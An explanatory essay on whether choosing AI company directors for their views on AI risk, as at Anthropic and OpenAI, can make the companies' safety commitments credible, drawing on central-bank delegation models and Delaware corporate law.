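# Choosing corporate directors for their views, and whether AI companies' safety commitments can then be believed

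## What it means to choose directors for their views, and when a safety promise is believable

A board of directors oversees a company's managers and can replace its chief executive. Most companies look for directors with business experience or useful contacts. A few AI companies have also considered candidates' beliefs about how dangerous artificial intelligence could become and how fast anyone should build it. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both say they aim to benefit humanity as well as earn money, and both have published promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be too dangerous.

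Directors who share a company's worries about safety may be the only people in it willing to stop a profitable release. But the founders or executives they would have to stop may also have chosen them. Anthropic's board, for example, picked the first members of the trust that now elects most of the company's directors. Kevin Frazier, who runs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' part in the choice could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors who want a profit, then let "self-appointed" individuals decide how much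 of that profit to give up.

### What a board does and who fills it

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In practice, directors leave daily work to the executives and make the large decisions themselves. According to the state's publication *The Delaware Way*, these include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, while some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

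*Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which stockholders tried to remove a chief executive by written consent. The Delaware court held the attempt ineffective because only the board can hire and fire officers. Stockholders who want a chief executive removed must therefore persuade the directors or replace them.

By default, stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove them with or without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, a rule that a Delaware court reaffirmed in 2010, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A company can depart from the default in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. The charter may set qualifications for directors. It may also create a special class of shares whose holders alone elect some of the directors,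 and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic used this device for its trust. The selector, the person or body with power to appoint directors, can thus be a founder, a trust, a foundation or the shareholders at large.

OpenAI is under nonprofit control. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as Stokel-Walker reports.

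OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status legally allows directors to weigh public safety against profit when they decide, say, whether to release a model, but it does much less to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to the public. In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares.

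Companies also like to point to their independent directors. An independent director is one without the employment, financial or family ties to the company that law or stock exchange rules treat as disqualifying. The definition concerns ties, and a person who agrees with the chief executive about everything can meet it. (Courts sometimes look further when they judge a particular dispute.)

### What a safety framework promises

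Most of the promises at issue are in safety frameworks, which are companies' published rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards, and when to delay or stop. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such rules at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

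One clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates how specific these promises are. This version of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The clause applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. To count as "highly capable", the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or else automated research must have dramatically sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and it promises: "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this."

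The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Otherwise, it commits only to "strongly consider" a pause.

So much depends on who judges whether the lead is significant and the argument is strong. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member who carries out the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust need to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance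 research center, points out that Anthropic could report an unacceptably high level of risk across the industry and still proceed.

### Screening directors for their views

Ideological screening means choosing or excluding directors for their beliefs. In AI companies, these are beliefs about AI risk and the pace of development. Selectors can apply stated criteria, draw on their own networks, or exclude people whose views they don't want on the board.

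Stated criteria are the easiest to see. Anthropic chose its first trustees after a year-long search for people with, among other qualities, "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI." This criterion probably tested belief as well as knowledge, since a candidate who thought the risks imaginary would have had trouble meeting it. Other criteria depend less on belief. When Anthropic announced a later trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trust's chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, from which an outsider can infer little about how much profit he would give up for safety.

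Companies can also select directors for their views through personal networks, without written criteria. Anthropic's first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed projects of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk has long been a leading concern. A selector who asks trusted colleagues for names will tend to hear names like these. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has now helped oversee both companies. Such overlap doesn't prove that anyone chose by acquaintance, since few people know the subject well.

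Exclusion is harder to observe, because nobody announces which candidates they decided not to invite, though a departure sometimes gives a hint. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Reiter, says that all the OpenAI board members who cared about safety are gone. Gioino adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the present board. Even if both statements are right, they don't show whether those directors lost their seats for their views or for dismissing Altman in 2023.

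To choose directors for their beliefs, a selector first has to find out what those beliefs are. The selector can start with a candidate's public statements, but a candidate gives up little by making them, and an ambitious one can guess what the selector hopes to hear. Affiliations reveal more about a candidate's circle than about the candidate's own judgment. Donations are better evidence because they cost the giver money, but in the United States the public can look up larger gifts to federal candidates and usually not gifts to charities.

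The labels people attach to directors are even rougher. A director is pro-safety if their own statements or record show willingness to give up speed or profit to reduce AI risk, and pro-acceleration if they show a belief that faster AI development is good and that restraint is the greater danger. Journalists often use these labels more loosely. Gioino calls the directors who left OpenAI after the 2023 dismissal "safety-focused," yet an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal.

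Worry about AI is also a poor guide to how someone would vote on a delay. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside lawyers. They write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders believe safety and commercial success go together. On this view, a company can lead on safety only if it also leads on technology. A director who finds AI terrifying but accepts that reasoning may vote against a delay.

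A vote to delay a model doesn't settle whether a safety promise is believable either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic postponed its next model in late November 2026 and its shares rose. At the time, the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The decision may have been sincere, but a delay that investors welcome is weak evidence of what the same people would do if investors opposed it.

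### Why a sincere promise may not be believable

A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders have reason to expect a company to keep even when it would benefit from breaking it. Credibility is difficult because a company may benefit from making a promise and later benefit from acting against it.

Suppose that in January a company promises to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. The company gives up nothing that day and benefits at once, as worried researchers take jobs there, cautious customers sign contracts, and legislators feel less urgency. In October a model fails the test. A rival is about to release something similar, and each month of delay means lost revenue. The researchers have already joined and the customers have already signed, so executives who consider only future consequences may do better to release the model, or to conclude that the test was badly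 designed. They may have been sincere in January, but anyone who could foresee this situation had a reason to doubt the promise.

A company can also change its promise before the moment comes to break it. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI also took on new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, so it was not simply loosening its rules.

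Either revision may be wise. Rules written in 2023 were bound to fit later models badly, and a promise that nobody could revise would also be dangerous. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a company revised its promise because it learned something or because the promise was expensive. The temptation to revise promises for profit has grown for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the new pressure to deliver profits will test the company's founding commitment.

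The January promise is credible only if something makes the company more likely to keep it than break it in October. Law can be part of the reason a company keeps its promise. OpenAI (2026) has published a second framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the company building it will hold it back at signs of trouble, either by choice or under compulsion. Where no law requires this, the company needs someone with the will and the power to insist on it. Choosing directors for their views is one way to try to put such a person on the board.

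### What a board needs to enforce a promise

Willingness is the first requirement. Enough directors to carry a vote must care more about keeping the promise than about the losses from keeping it, even when those losses are greatest.

Directors also need information, and they learn about a model largely from the executives who want to release it. Under Delaware law, directors are expected to read management's reports critically, but they are also protected when they rely on those reports in good faith, so a director who accepts a reassuring summary has usually done nothing wrong. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information from the company, but Morley and colleagues explain that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

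A board can know that a release is dangerous and still lack clear legal authority or a procedure to stop it. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, although a committee of the foundation can halt the release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to make such decisions. Any board can threaten to dismiss the chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model.

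The last requirement is that directors be hard to replace. Directors whom executives or investors can easily remove may give in before anyone asks them to. A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Fried expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly oppose their plans. He considers this a strength because it stops the trustees from going too far, but it is a weakness for anyone who hopes the trust will resist investors. Formal protection may not be enough. OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders in 2023, but most of them still lost their seats after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

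Screening directly affects only directors' willingness to act. It may also improve their information a little, if the people it favours know how to read a safety evaluation and what to ask about it. But it doesn't give directors the right to see the evaluation, the authority to act on it, or protection from removal. A selector who picked directors for their caution may still have the power to replace them when that caution costs the company money.

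## How a director's priorities can make a company's promise believable

Governments had trouble making promises about inflation believable long before AI companies made promises about safety. A government can promise low inflation, wait until workers and firms have agreed on wages with that promise in mind, and then create extra money to raise employment for a while. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a policy that looks best in advance no longer looks best once other people have acted on it. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does.

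### A central banker who is stricter than the government

A simplified version of the model needs only one formula. Suppose that output rises above its normal level only when inflation turns out higher than people expected, by one point for each point of surprise. The government would like output to be k points above normal, but it also dislikes inflation. It tries to make this loss as small as possible:

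loss = (output gap − k)² + c × inflation²

The output gap is the difference between actual and normal output, and c is the weight the government puts on inflation.

Once workers have agreed on their wages, their expectations are fixed, and the government's best choice of inflation is (expected inflation + k) ÷ (1 + c). If k = 2 and c = 1, the government would choose 1% when workers believed a promise of zero inflation, and 1.5% when they expected 1%. Workers can work this out too, so they expect the only rate at which their expectation matches the government's choice, which is k/c, or 2% here. Since that rate surprises nobody, output stays at its normal level and the inflation creates no extra jobs.

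If the government instead gives the decision to someone whose c is 4, expected inflation falls to 0.5%, because workers know that person's priorities. Rogoff pointed out in a conference paper the following year, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, that the legislature may later complain that this central banker keeps interest rates too high. The complaint will be sincere, because once wages are fixed the legislature does prefer more inflation. But it will reappoint the central banker, because next year's expectations depend on who is in charge.

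The drawback appears when there is an unexpected shock. Suppose a jump in oil prices threatens to cut output by 3 points. A policymaker with weight c lets inflation rise by 3 ÷ (1 + c) and lets output fall by the rest. The government, with its weight of 1, would split the damage evenly. A stricter central banker would let output fall further. The table shows the results for several central bankers. Its last column gives the government's average loss, measured with its weight of 1, if a shock of this size in either direction hits every year.

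| Central banker's weight on inflation | Usual inflation | Extra inflation after the shock | Output lost after the shock | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the government) | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 12.5 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.6 points | 2.4 points | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0 points | 3.0 points | 13.0 |

With these numbers the best weight is about 2.3. The government always gains from appointing a central banker slightly stricter than itself. Its own response to shocks is already the best one, so a small departure from it does almost no harm, while the fall in usual inflation is an immediate gain. As the weight rises further, the harm from distorted responses starts to outweigh the benefit of lower inflation. Rogoff proved that the ideal weight is large but finite. In the table, a central banker who cares only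 about inflation leaves the government worse off than if it had never delegated.

### How far the comparison holds for an AI company

An AI company's founders or executives are in the government's position, and a director who can veto releases is in the central banker's. Inflation corresponds to the risk the company takes when it releases models, and output corresponds to its revenue and its position among competitors. In the formula, k is what executives hope to gain by moving faster than they promised, and the weight c is how much they care about harm to other people. Workers who agree to modest wages are like the researchers who join the company because of its safety promise, and the legislators who leave it alone. An oil shock would be an event the company's rules did not foresee, such as a wave of cyberattacks that a withheld model could help stop. A director who cared only about risk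 might still withhold the model.

In AI development, as in monetary policy, the benefits of a decision can also arrive before the harms. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) pointed out that looser policy raises employment within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore loosen too much even without breaking any promise. Similarly, releasing an AI model brings in revenue at once, while its harms may take much longer to appear.

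But the comparison fails in several ways, most of which make the company's problem harder. In Rogoff's model, the government gains nothing on average from creating inflation, because everyone expects it, so the government welcomes a constraint. A company that releases a risky AI model earns money whether or not anyone expected the release. Appointing a cautious director means giving up some of that money, which the company will do willingly only if researchers, customers or legislators reward it enough.

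The government Rogoff describes wants what is best for society but can't stick to it. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company, and executives may count only part of that harm even when they are thinking calmly. So a director who seems too strict to the executives may be about right for everyone else.

Statistical offices publish inflation every month, so the public soon finds out whether a central banker is as strict as advertised. If AI catastrophes are rare, however, a run of releases without one shows little about how carefully the board decided. A central bank also has no rival issuing the same currency, whereas a company that holds back a model may see a competitor release a similar one. A central banker can set interest rates directly, while a director has one vote among several and depends on management for much of what she knows.

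Svensson later argued, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, that a government can do better by giving an ordinary central banker a lower inflation target than by choosing a special kind of person. The lower target removes the inflation bias without distorting the response to shocks. The equivalent for an AI company would be an ordinary board with a stricter safety framework. Herrendorf and Lockwood replied, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, that the person still matters when nobody can write instructions for every case. This reply seems strong for AI, because between revisions of a safety framework someone has to judge what the rules require of a model nobody foresaw when writing them.

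### Why a like-minded director is the wrong choice

Political scientists usually give the opposite advice about delegation. Under the "ally principle", a boss who delegates a decision should choose the person whose goals are closest to the boss's own. The delegate will learn facts the boss doesn't have and then choose whatever suits the delegate best, so the closer their goals, the better the boss will like the result. In models like those Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) examined in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, the principle holds as long as delegates can reliably carry out the policy they choose.

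The principle assumes that the boss's goals won't change between the appointment and the decision, but a boss who is trying to make a commitment can't count on that. A founder who promises caution in January may want to release the model in October, and a director who shares the founder's goals will then want to release it too. Hammond, Glazer and Bendor (2001), in *Theories of Delegation*, therefore treat the choice of an ally and the use of delegation to solve commitment problems as separate topics. To make the promise credible, the founder needs a director who will still favor caution after the founder no longer does.

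A founder who looks for directors who "share our view of AI risk" may simply be choosing allies. Such directors can be sincerely worried about AI and still not make the company's promise to delay any more credible.

Different priorities don't help without independence either. De Haan and Eijffinger (2016) explain in *The politics of central bank independence* that in Rogoff's model, only a central banker who is both strict and independent changes the outcome. An independent central banker with the government's own preferences would do what the government would have done anyway, and so would a strict one who had to follow the government's orders.

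### What happens if the director can be replaced

McCallum had questioned the whole approach on this ground fifteen years before he defended independence. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that a contract between a government and its central bank doesn't remove the government's motive to break its promise. The contract can "merely relocate it", since a government that wanted to inflate may now want to change the contract instead. Rogoff had considered a blunter form of this objection in his conference paper, that the central bank is a "mere veil" and the government will overrule it as soon as they seriously disagree.

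Suppose a new model has a 0.05 chance of causing harm worth 1,000, so the expected harm is 50. The chief executive gives harm to others a weight of 0.3 and counts it as 15. A pro-safety director gives it full weight and counts it as 50. She can veto the release. The executive can have her replaced by someone more agreeable, at a removal cost of 8 in legal fees, lost time and departing staff.

If the release would earn 20, the executive would gain 20 − 15 = 5. Replacing the director would cost 8, so her veto would stand. If the release would earn 40, the executive would gain 40 − 15 = 25, or 17 after the cost of replacing her. The director would still object, because 40 is less than the expected harm of 50, but the executive would replace her and the company would release the model.

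The executive wants to release anything that earns more than 15, and will replace the director for anything that earns more than 23. So the director can stop only releases that earn between 15 and 23, a range as wide as the removal cost. Making her more cautious doesn't widen this range, because a director who gave harm a weight of only 0.46 would already object to every release earning less than 23 and would stop the same ones. To make the veto hold for a release that earns 40, the company would have to raise the removal cost above 25.

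The executive's priorities also matter. If the chance of harm were 0.12 instead of 0.05, the executive would count the harm as 36 and gain only 4 from a release that earned 40. The same removal cost of 8 would then exceed the gain and protect the director. A cautious board can accomplish more with a somewhat cautious chief executive than with an indifferent one.

Some economists regard a limited power to override as an advantage. Lohmann (1992) modelled a government that appoints a strict central banker but can override or dismiss her if it accepts a fixed penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit, so the government leaves her alone and inflation stays low. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the penalty, and the central banker, knowing this, gives way far enough to avoid being overruled. The arrangement keeps most of the commitment and avoids the rigidity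 that makes Rogoff's very strict central banker so damaging. Similarly, British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Jesse Fried defends the stockholders' power over Anthropic's trust on similar grounds.

Lohmann's argument fits the example poorly, though. Her government overrides the central banker when a shock has made inflation useful to society, whereas the chief executive overrides the director when a release has become profitable enough, even though at 40 it still does more expected harm than good. If the release were worth 60 to society, a director with a weight of 1 would approve it without any pressure. An easy override is a useful safeguard if the director is too cautious or mistaken about the risk, but if the director has judged the risk correctly, it lets the company break its promise when doing so is most profitable.

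A promise's credibility also depends on how the penalty for changing the arrangement grows with the size of the change. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, studied a government that can change its central banker's incentives after people have formed their expectations. In his model, which Rotondi (2000) sets out in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, the penalty is very small for small changes and grows with the square of the change, so the government always makes at least a small one. With the same numbers as before (a weight of 1 on output and one point of output for each point of surprise), usual inflation falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4φ) of what it would be without delegation, where φ measures how much the government minds the penalty. At φ = 1, a fifth of the inflation remains, and it disappears only if φ is infinite. For a company, small changes might mean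 narrowing a committee's remit or redefining a threshold, either of which attracts less attention than dismissing a director.

Jensen also found that delegation can weaken a government's reason to keep a promise. Governments deal with the public repeatedly, so fear of losing people's trust can make them keep a promise even without delegation. Suppose the public punishes a broken promise by expecting high inflation for one period. With the numbers above, a government that sets its own policy will keep its word if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If it delegates and φ is 1, it has to value next year at least five-sixths as much. Losing trust is a milder punishment in this case, because delegation keeps inflation lower even when the government is distrusted. A company could be in a similar position if outsiders kept trusting its board after the executives had broken a promise.

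Rotondi thought Jensen had overlooked that a central banker can build a reputation of her own, and that a government that undermines her loses the benefit of it. With this included, promises could be credible without impossibly high replacement costs. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, his later reply to McCallum with John Driffill, showed that with replacement costs and suitable incentives, delegation can keep inflation at zero even where governments are too impatient to do so themselves. A director whose resignation would alarm researchers and customers could make a company's promise credible in the same way, since her reputation would be part of the cost of replacing her.

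Delay can also protect a director. Rogoff argued that a central bank's independence is useful even if the legislature can revoke it, as long as revoking it takes time. He added that the delay depends on disagreement among legislators, because if they all wanted to reverse the bank's decision, none of them would use the procedures that slow things down. Similarly, a notice period or a supermajority rule at a company protects a director only while some of the people who could remove her are on her side.

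### What happened to central bank governors

Central banks provide much evidence on both halves of the argument. On priorities, de Haan and Eijffinger describe an index of central bankers' conservatism that Christopher Adolph built in 2013 from their careers. He scored years in finance or at a finance ministry as conservative, and years at a central bank or elsewhere in government as liberal. A one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism was associated with inflation about 1.5 percentage points lower in advanced countries and 1 point lower in developing ones. The effect was stronger where the central bank was independent, as Rogoff's model implies. However, Adolph had sorted the jobs partly by how they related to inflation. De Haan and Eijffinger also cite a study of 20 rich countries in which governors' party affiliation predicted their policy but their professional background did not.

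There is more evidence about replacement. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. In doubtful cases, they used news coverage to judge whether short-term politics had motivated the change, which leaves room for error. They classed 38% of the changes as politically motivated (48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies). Governors who left in changes classed as political had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

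After the announcement of a politically motivated change of central bank governor, interest rates fell, growth rose for a while and inflation went up. Bolhuis and colleagues adjusted for earlier economic trends, since governments may also replace governors because trouble is coming. Forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by half a percentage point to a full point within two years when the new governor had unorthodox ideas about monetary policy, but did not change them when the new governor was orthodox. Outsiders apparently considered whom the government had chosen as well as the political motive for the change.

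Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no relationship between how independent a central bank was on paper and how often politics decided who ran it. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2023) covers 316 appointments across 57 countries, using governors' biographies, press coverage and a survey of 289 academics to judge how independent each governor was when appointed. Where reforms protected governors from interference and also gave central banks more power, politicians tended to appoint governors with closer ties to the government. The paper calls this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. The gap between law and practice was smaller in countries under outside pressure, such as those trying to join the European Union.

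The same could happen at a company, because founders who can't dismiss directors have a stronger reason to choose obliging ones at the start. The effect of the removal cost in the worked example therefore depends on who fills the seat, since a high cost protects a loyal director just as much as a cautious one.

A low rate of dismissals isn't strong evidence of independence either. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that rising populist rhetoric was associated with weaker legal protection for the central bank, but not with more early dismissals of governors. They suggest that dismissing a governor is visible and can hurt the government, and that pressure may make it unnecessary. In the worked example, the director might well approve the release that earns 40 so that she keeps her seat for the next decision. Outsiders would see a pro-safety director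 approve a model, with no sign of a conflict. OpenAI's board in 2023 was unusual partly because the conflict became public.

### What outsiders can learn from a board's decision

Even a board that stops few releases can give outsiders useful information. Outsiders usually can't examine a model as closely as its developer can, but they can see whether the company released it and may know something about the people who approved the decision.

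Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker may sometimes do better to consult a source that leans one way than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser who nearly always favours a certain kind of action recommends against it, the leader learns something that a neutral adviser's objection could not convey.

Suppose outsiders think that 20% of new models are unsafe. A pro-safety board approves 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, while a pro-acceleration board approves 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. Out of every 100 models, the pro-safety board approves 72 safe ones and 2 unsafe ones, so an approved model has a 2-in-74 chance of being unsafe, or about 3%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

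| Board | Chance the model is unsafe if the board approves | Chance the model is unsafe if the board refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-safety | 3% | 69% |
| Pro-acceleration | 17% | 83% |

The pro-acceleration board approves almost everything, so its approval barely changes the original 20% estimate that a model is unsafe. Approval from the cautious board is more reassuring to an outsider. A refusal by the pro-acceleration board is the stronger warning, but it is rare. That board refuses only about 5 models in 100 and approves 16 of the 20 unsafe ones.

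A more cautious board's decisions aren't always more informative. The pro-safety board in the table is wrong equally often about safe and unsafe models, so its approvals and refusals are equally strong evidence. Suppose a much stricter board approved only 60% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones. Its approval would lower the risk that a model is unsafe to 0.4%, but its refusal would raise that risk only to 38%. Executives would have some grounds for ignoring a refusal, because the board refuses so many safe models.

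These figures also assume that the board is free to refuse. If pressure from executives makes the pro-safety board give in on half the models it would otherwise have refused, it approves 95% of safe models and 55% of unsafe ones, and an approved model has a 13% chance of being unsafe. The board's approval then loses most of its power to reassure, even though the directors' beliefs are the same. Outsiders can learn even less when a board can stop a release but doesn't have to approve it, because a board that doesn't intervene may never have reviewed the model.

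*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) analyses a similar problem in politics. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, opened relations with communist China, and Menachem Begin, an Israeli hawk, returned the Sinai to Egypt. Voters know less than their leaders about whether such a policy will work. When a hawk proposes peace, voters have less reason to suspect he is just following his ideology, so they are more likely to believe circumstances require it. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that a policy's credibility depends on the combination of the policy and the person proposing it.

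In an earlier draft from 1995, they listed conditions that make such reversals more likely. The change should be large and rare, leaders should need public support for it, and its results should be far enough off that people have to judge by the proposal itself. Decisions about very powerful models are often large and rare, with results far in the future. They also found that right-wing parties are still more likely to carry out moderate right-wing policies, and that the surprise matters only for extreme ones. By analogy, outsiders probably learn little from who approved a routine update.

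Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish questions of information, on which everyone might agree once they knew the facts, from questions of values, on which they never would. A surprising decision is persuasive only when the question is one of information. If a pro-safety board approves a model because its tests went well, a worried outsider can take comfort from that. If the board approves the model because it believes the benefits justify a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, the outsider learns about the board's values but still has to worry about the risk.

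### Is the appointment itself a signal?

This assumes that outsiders know a director's priorities. Rogoff mentions a standard objection, that the public can never be certain what a central banker really wants. He replies that people can still sort candidates into groups that are more or less likely to hold particular priorities, judging by their careers, their friends and their past statements. The people who select AI companies' directors rely on the same imperfect evidence.

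Outsiders might also learn something from the company's willingness to appoint a cautious director. A signal is convincing if sending it is worse for a company that doesn't mean its promise than for one that does. In the earlier example, the release earns 40. An executive who gives harm a weight of 0.3 counts the harm as 15, and so would lose 25 if a director whom nobody could remove vetoed the release. An executive with a weight of 0.9 counts the harm as 45 and doesn't want the release anyway, and so would lose nothing from the veto.

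Now suppose that appointing the director is worth 15 to the company, because it makes hiring easier and regulators friendlier. If nobody can remove her, only the careful executive would appoint her, so outsiders can infer from the appointment that the executive is careful. If removing her costs 8, the careless executive can also appoint her, gain the 15, replace her when the profitable release comes up, and end up 7 ahead. The company might lose part of the 15 when she leaves, but only if researchers and regulators notice and react, and that loss is part of the cost of removing her.

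Cukierman and Tommasi's reasoning suggests that who makes the appointment also matters. A founder who has warned about AI for years might choose a pro-safety director out of friendship or habit, and outsiders would learn little from the choice. The same choice by a founder known for wanting to go faster would be more surprising, and more informative if he couldn't easily undo it. The director would also need enough allies on the board to win a vote. A careless founder gives up nothing by appointing one cautious director to a board of nine, because the other eight can outvote her.

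## What the law asks of directors and whether it counts shared beliefs

A founder or trust that puts a cautious director on the board can't legally require her to keep voting for caution. Every director of a Delaware company has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act carefully, loyally and in good faith for someone else's benefit. She owes that duty to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, regardless of who put her on the board.

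### Directors who represent a cause

Investors challenged this rule in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, which a Delaware court decided in April 2026. One class of stockholders had its own director on the board. They argued that this director had an unwritten obligation to vote against deals that would harm them, and called any other view "absurd". The judge disagreed, because a director with that obligation would serve two masters whose interests could easily diverge, and a director who puts the investor that appointed her ahead of the company breaches the duty of loyalty.

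Lawyers call directors who represent a particular group "constituency directors". Gelter and Helleringer (2015), in *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed*, suggest that the law treats them almost hypocritically. Germany, for example, gives employee representatives half the seats on the supervisory boards of its largest companies, but expects them to pursue the same goal as the other directors. In practice, such directors lean towards the people they represent. In one study that Gelter and Helleringer cite, researchers gave Swedish directors hypothetical conflicts between employees and shareholders, and the employee representatives were more likely to side with employees.

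Courts seldom stop a director from pursuing a cause, because they rarely examine whose interests a business decision served. Gelter and Helleringer conclude that the "interest of the corporation" is in practice whatever the board settles on after discussion. A pro-safety director can therefore pursue her cause as long as she can present it as good for the company, for instance by pointing out that an accident would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Henry Ford lost a case against his shareholders in 1919, but Gelter and Helleringer think he could probably have won if he had not testified that his company's aim was to do good for everyone and "incidentally to make money."

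A director's duty to the company can also limit what she tells the people who chose her. But in 2013 a Delaware judge wrote that a stockholder whose acknowledged representative sits on the board may generally see the same information as that director. Gelter and Helleringer were unsure whether earlier cases supported this. The question could matter to Anthropic's trustees, whose own right to information has exceptions.

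### What makes a director independent

Stock exchanges use fairly mechanical tests of independence. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director isn't independent if she worked for the company in the past three years or if a close relative was one of its executives then. She also isn't independent if the company paid her more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period, apart from her fees as a director. Most listed companies must have a majority of independent directors, but the exchanges exempt "controlled companies" such as Anthropic.

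Delaware courts ask whether a director could judge a particular decision on its merits. The question often comes up when stockholders want to sue executives or directors on the company's behalf. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the stockholders have to persuade a judge that at least half the directors couldn't make that decision impartially.

In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, the judge, Strine (2003), considered much more than financial ties in deciding whether directors were impartial. Four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, had sold shares a few weeks before bad results made the share price fall 21% in a day. Stockholders accused them of insider trading. Oracle asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. In a 1,110-page report, they recommended dropping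 the case. But one of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators. Another had given the university large sums, and Ellison had talked publicly about a much larger gift. Because of these ties, Strine refused to end the lawsuit, although nobody could have had the two professors fired.

"Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," Strine wrote. People also act out of friendship and collegiality, and some try to follow "a guiding creed or set of moral values." He mentioned creeds to show that money isn't people's only motive. His decision rested on the ties to Stanford, and he didn't rule that two people with the same creed are biased in each other's favor.

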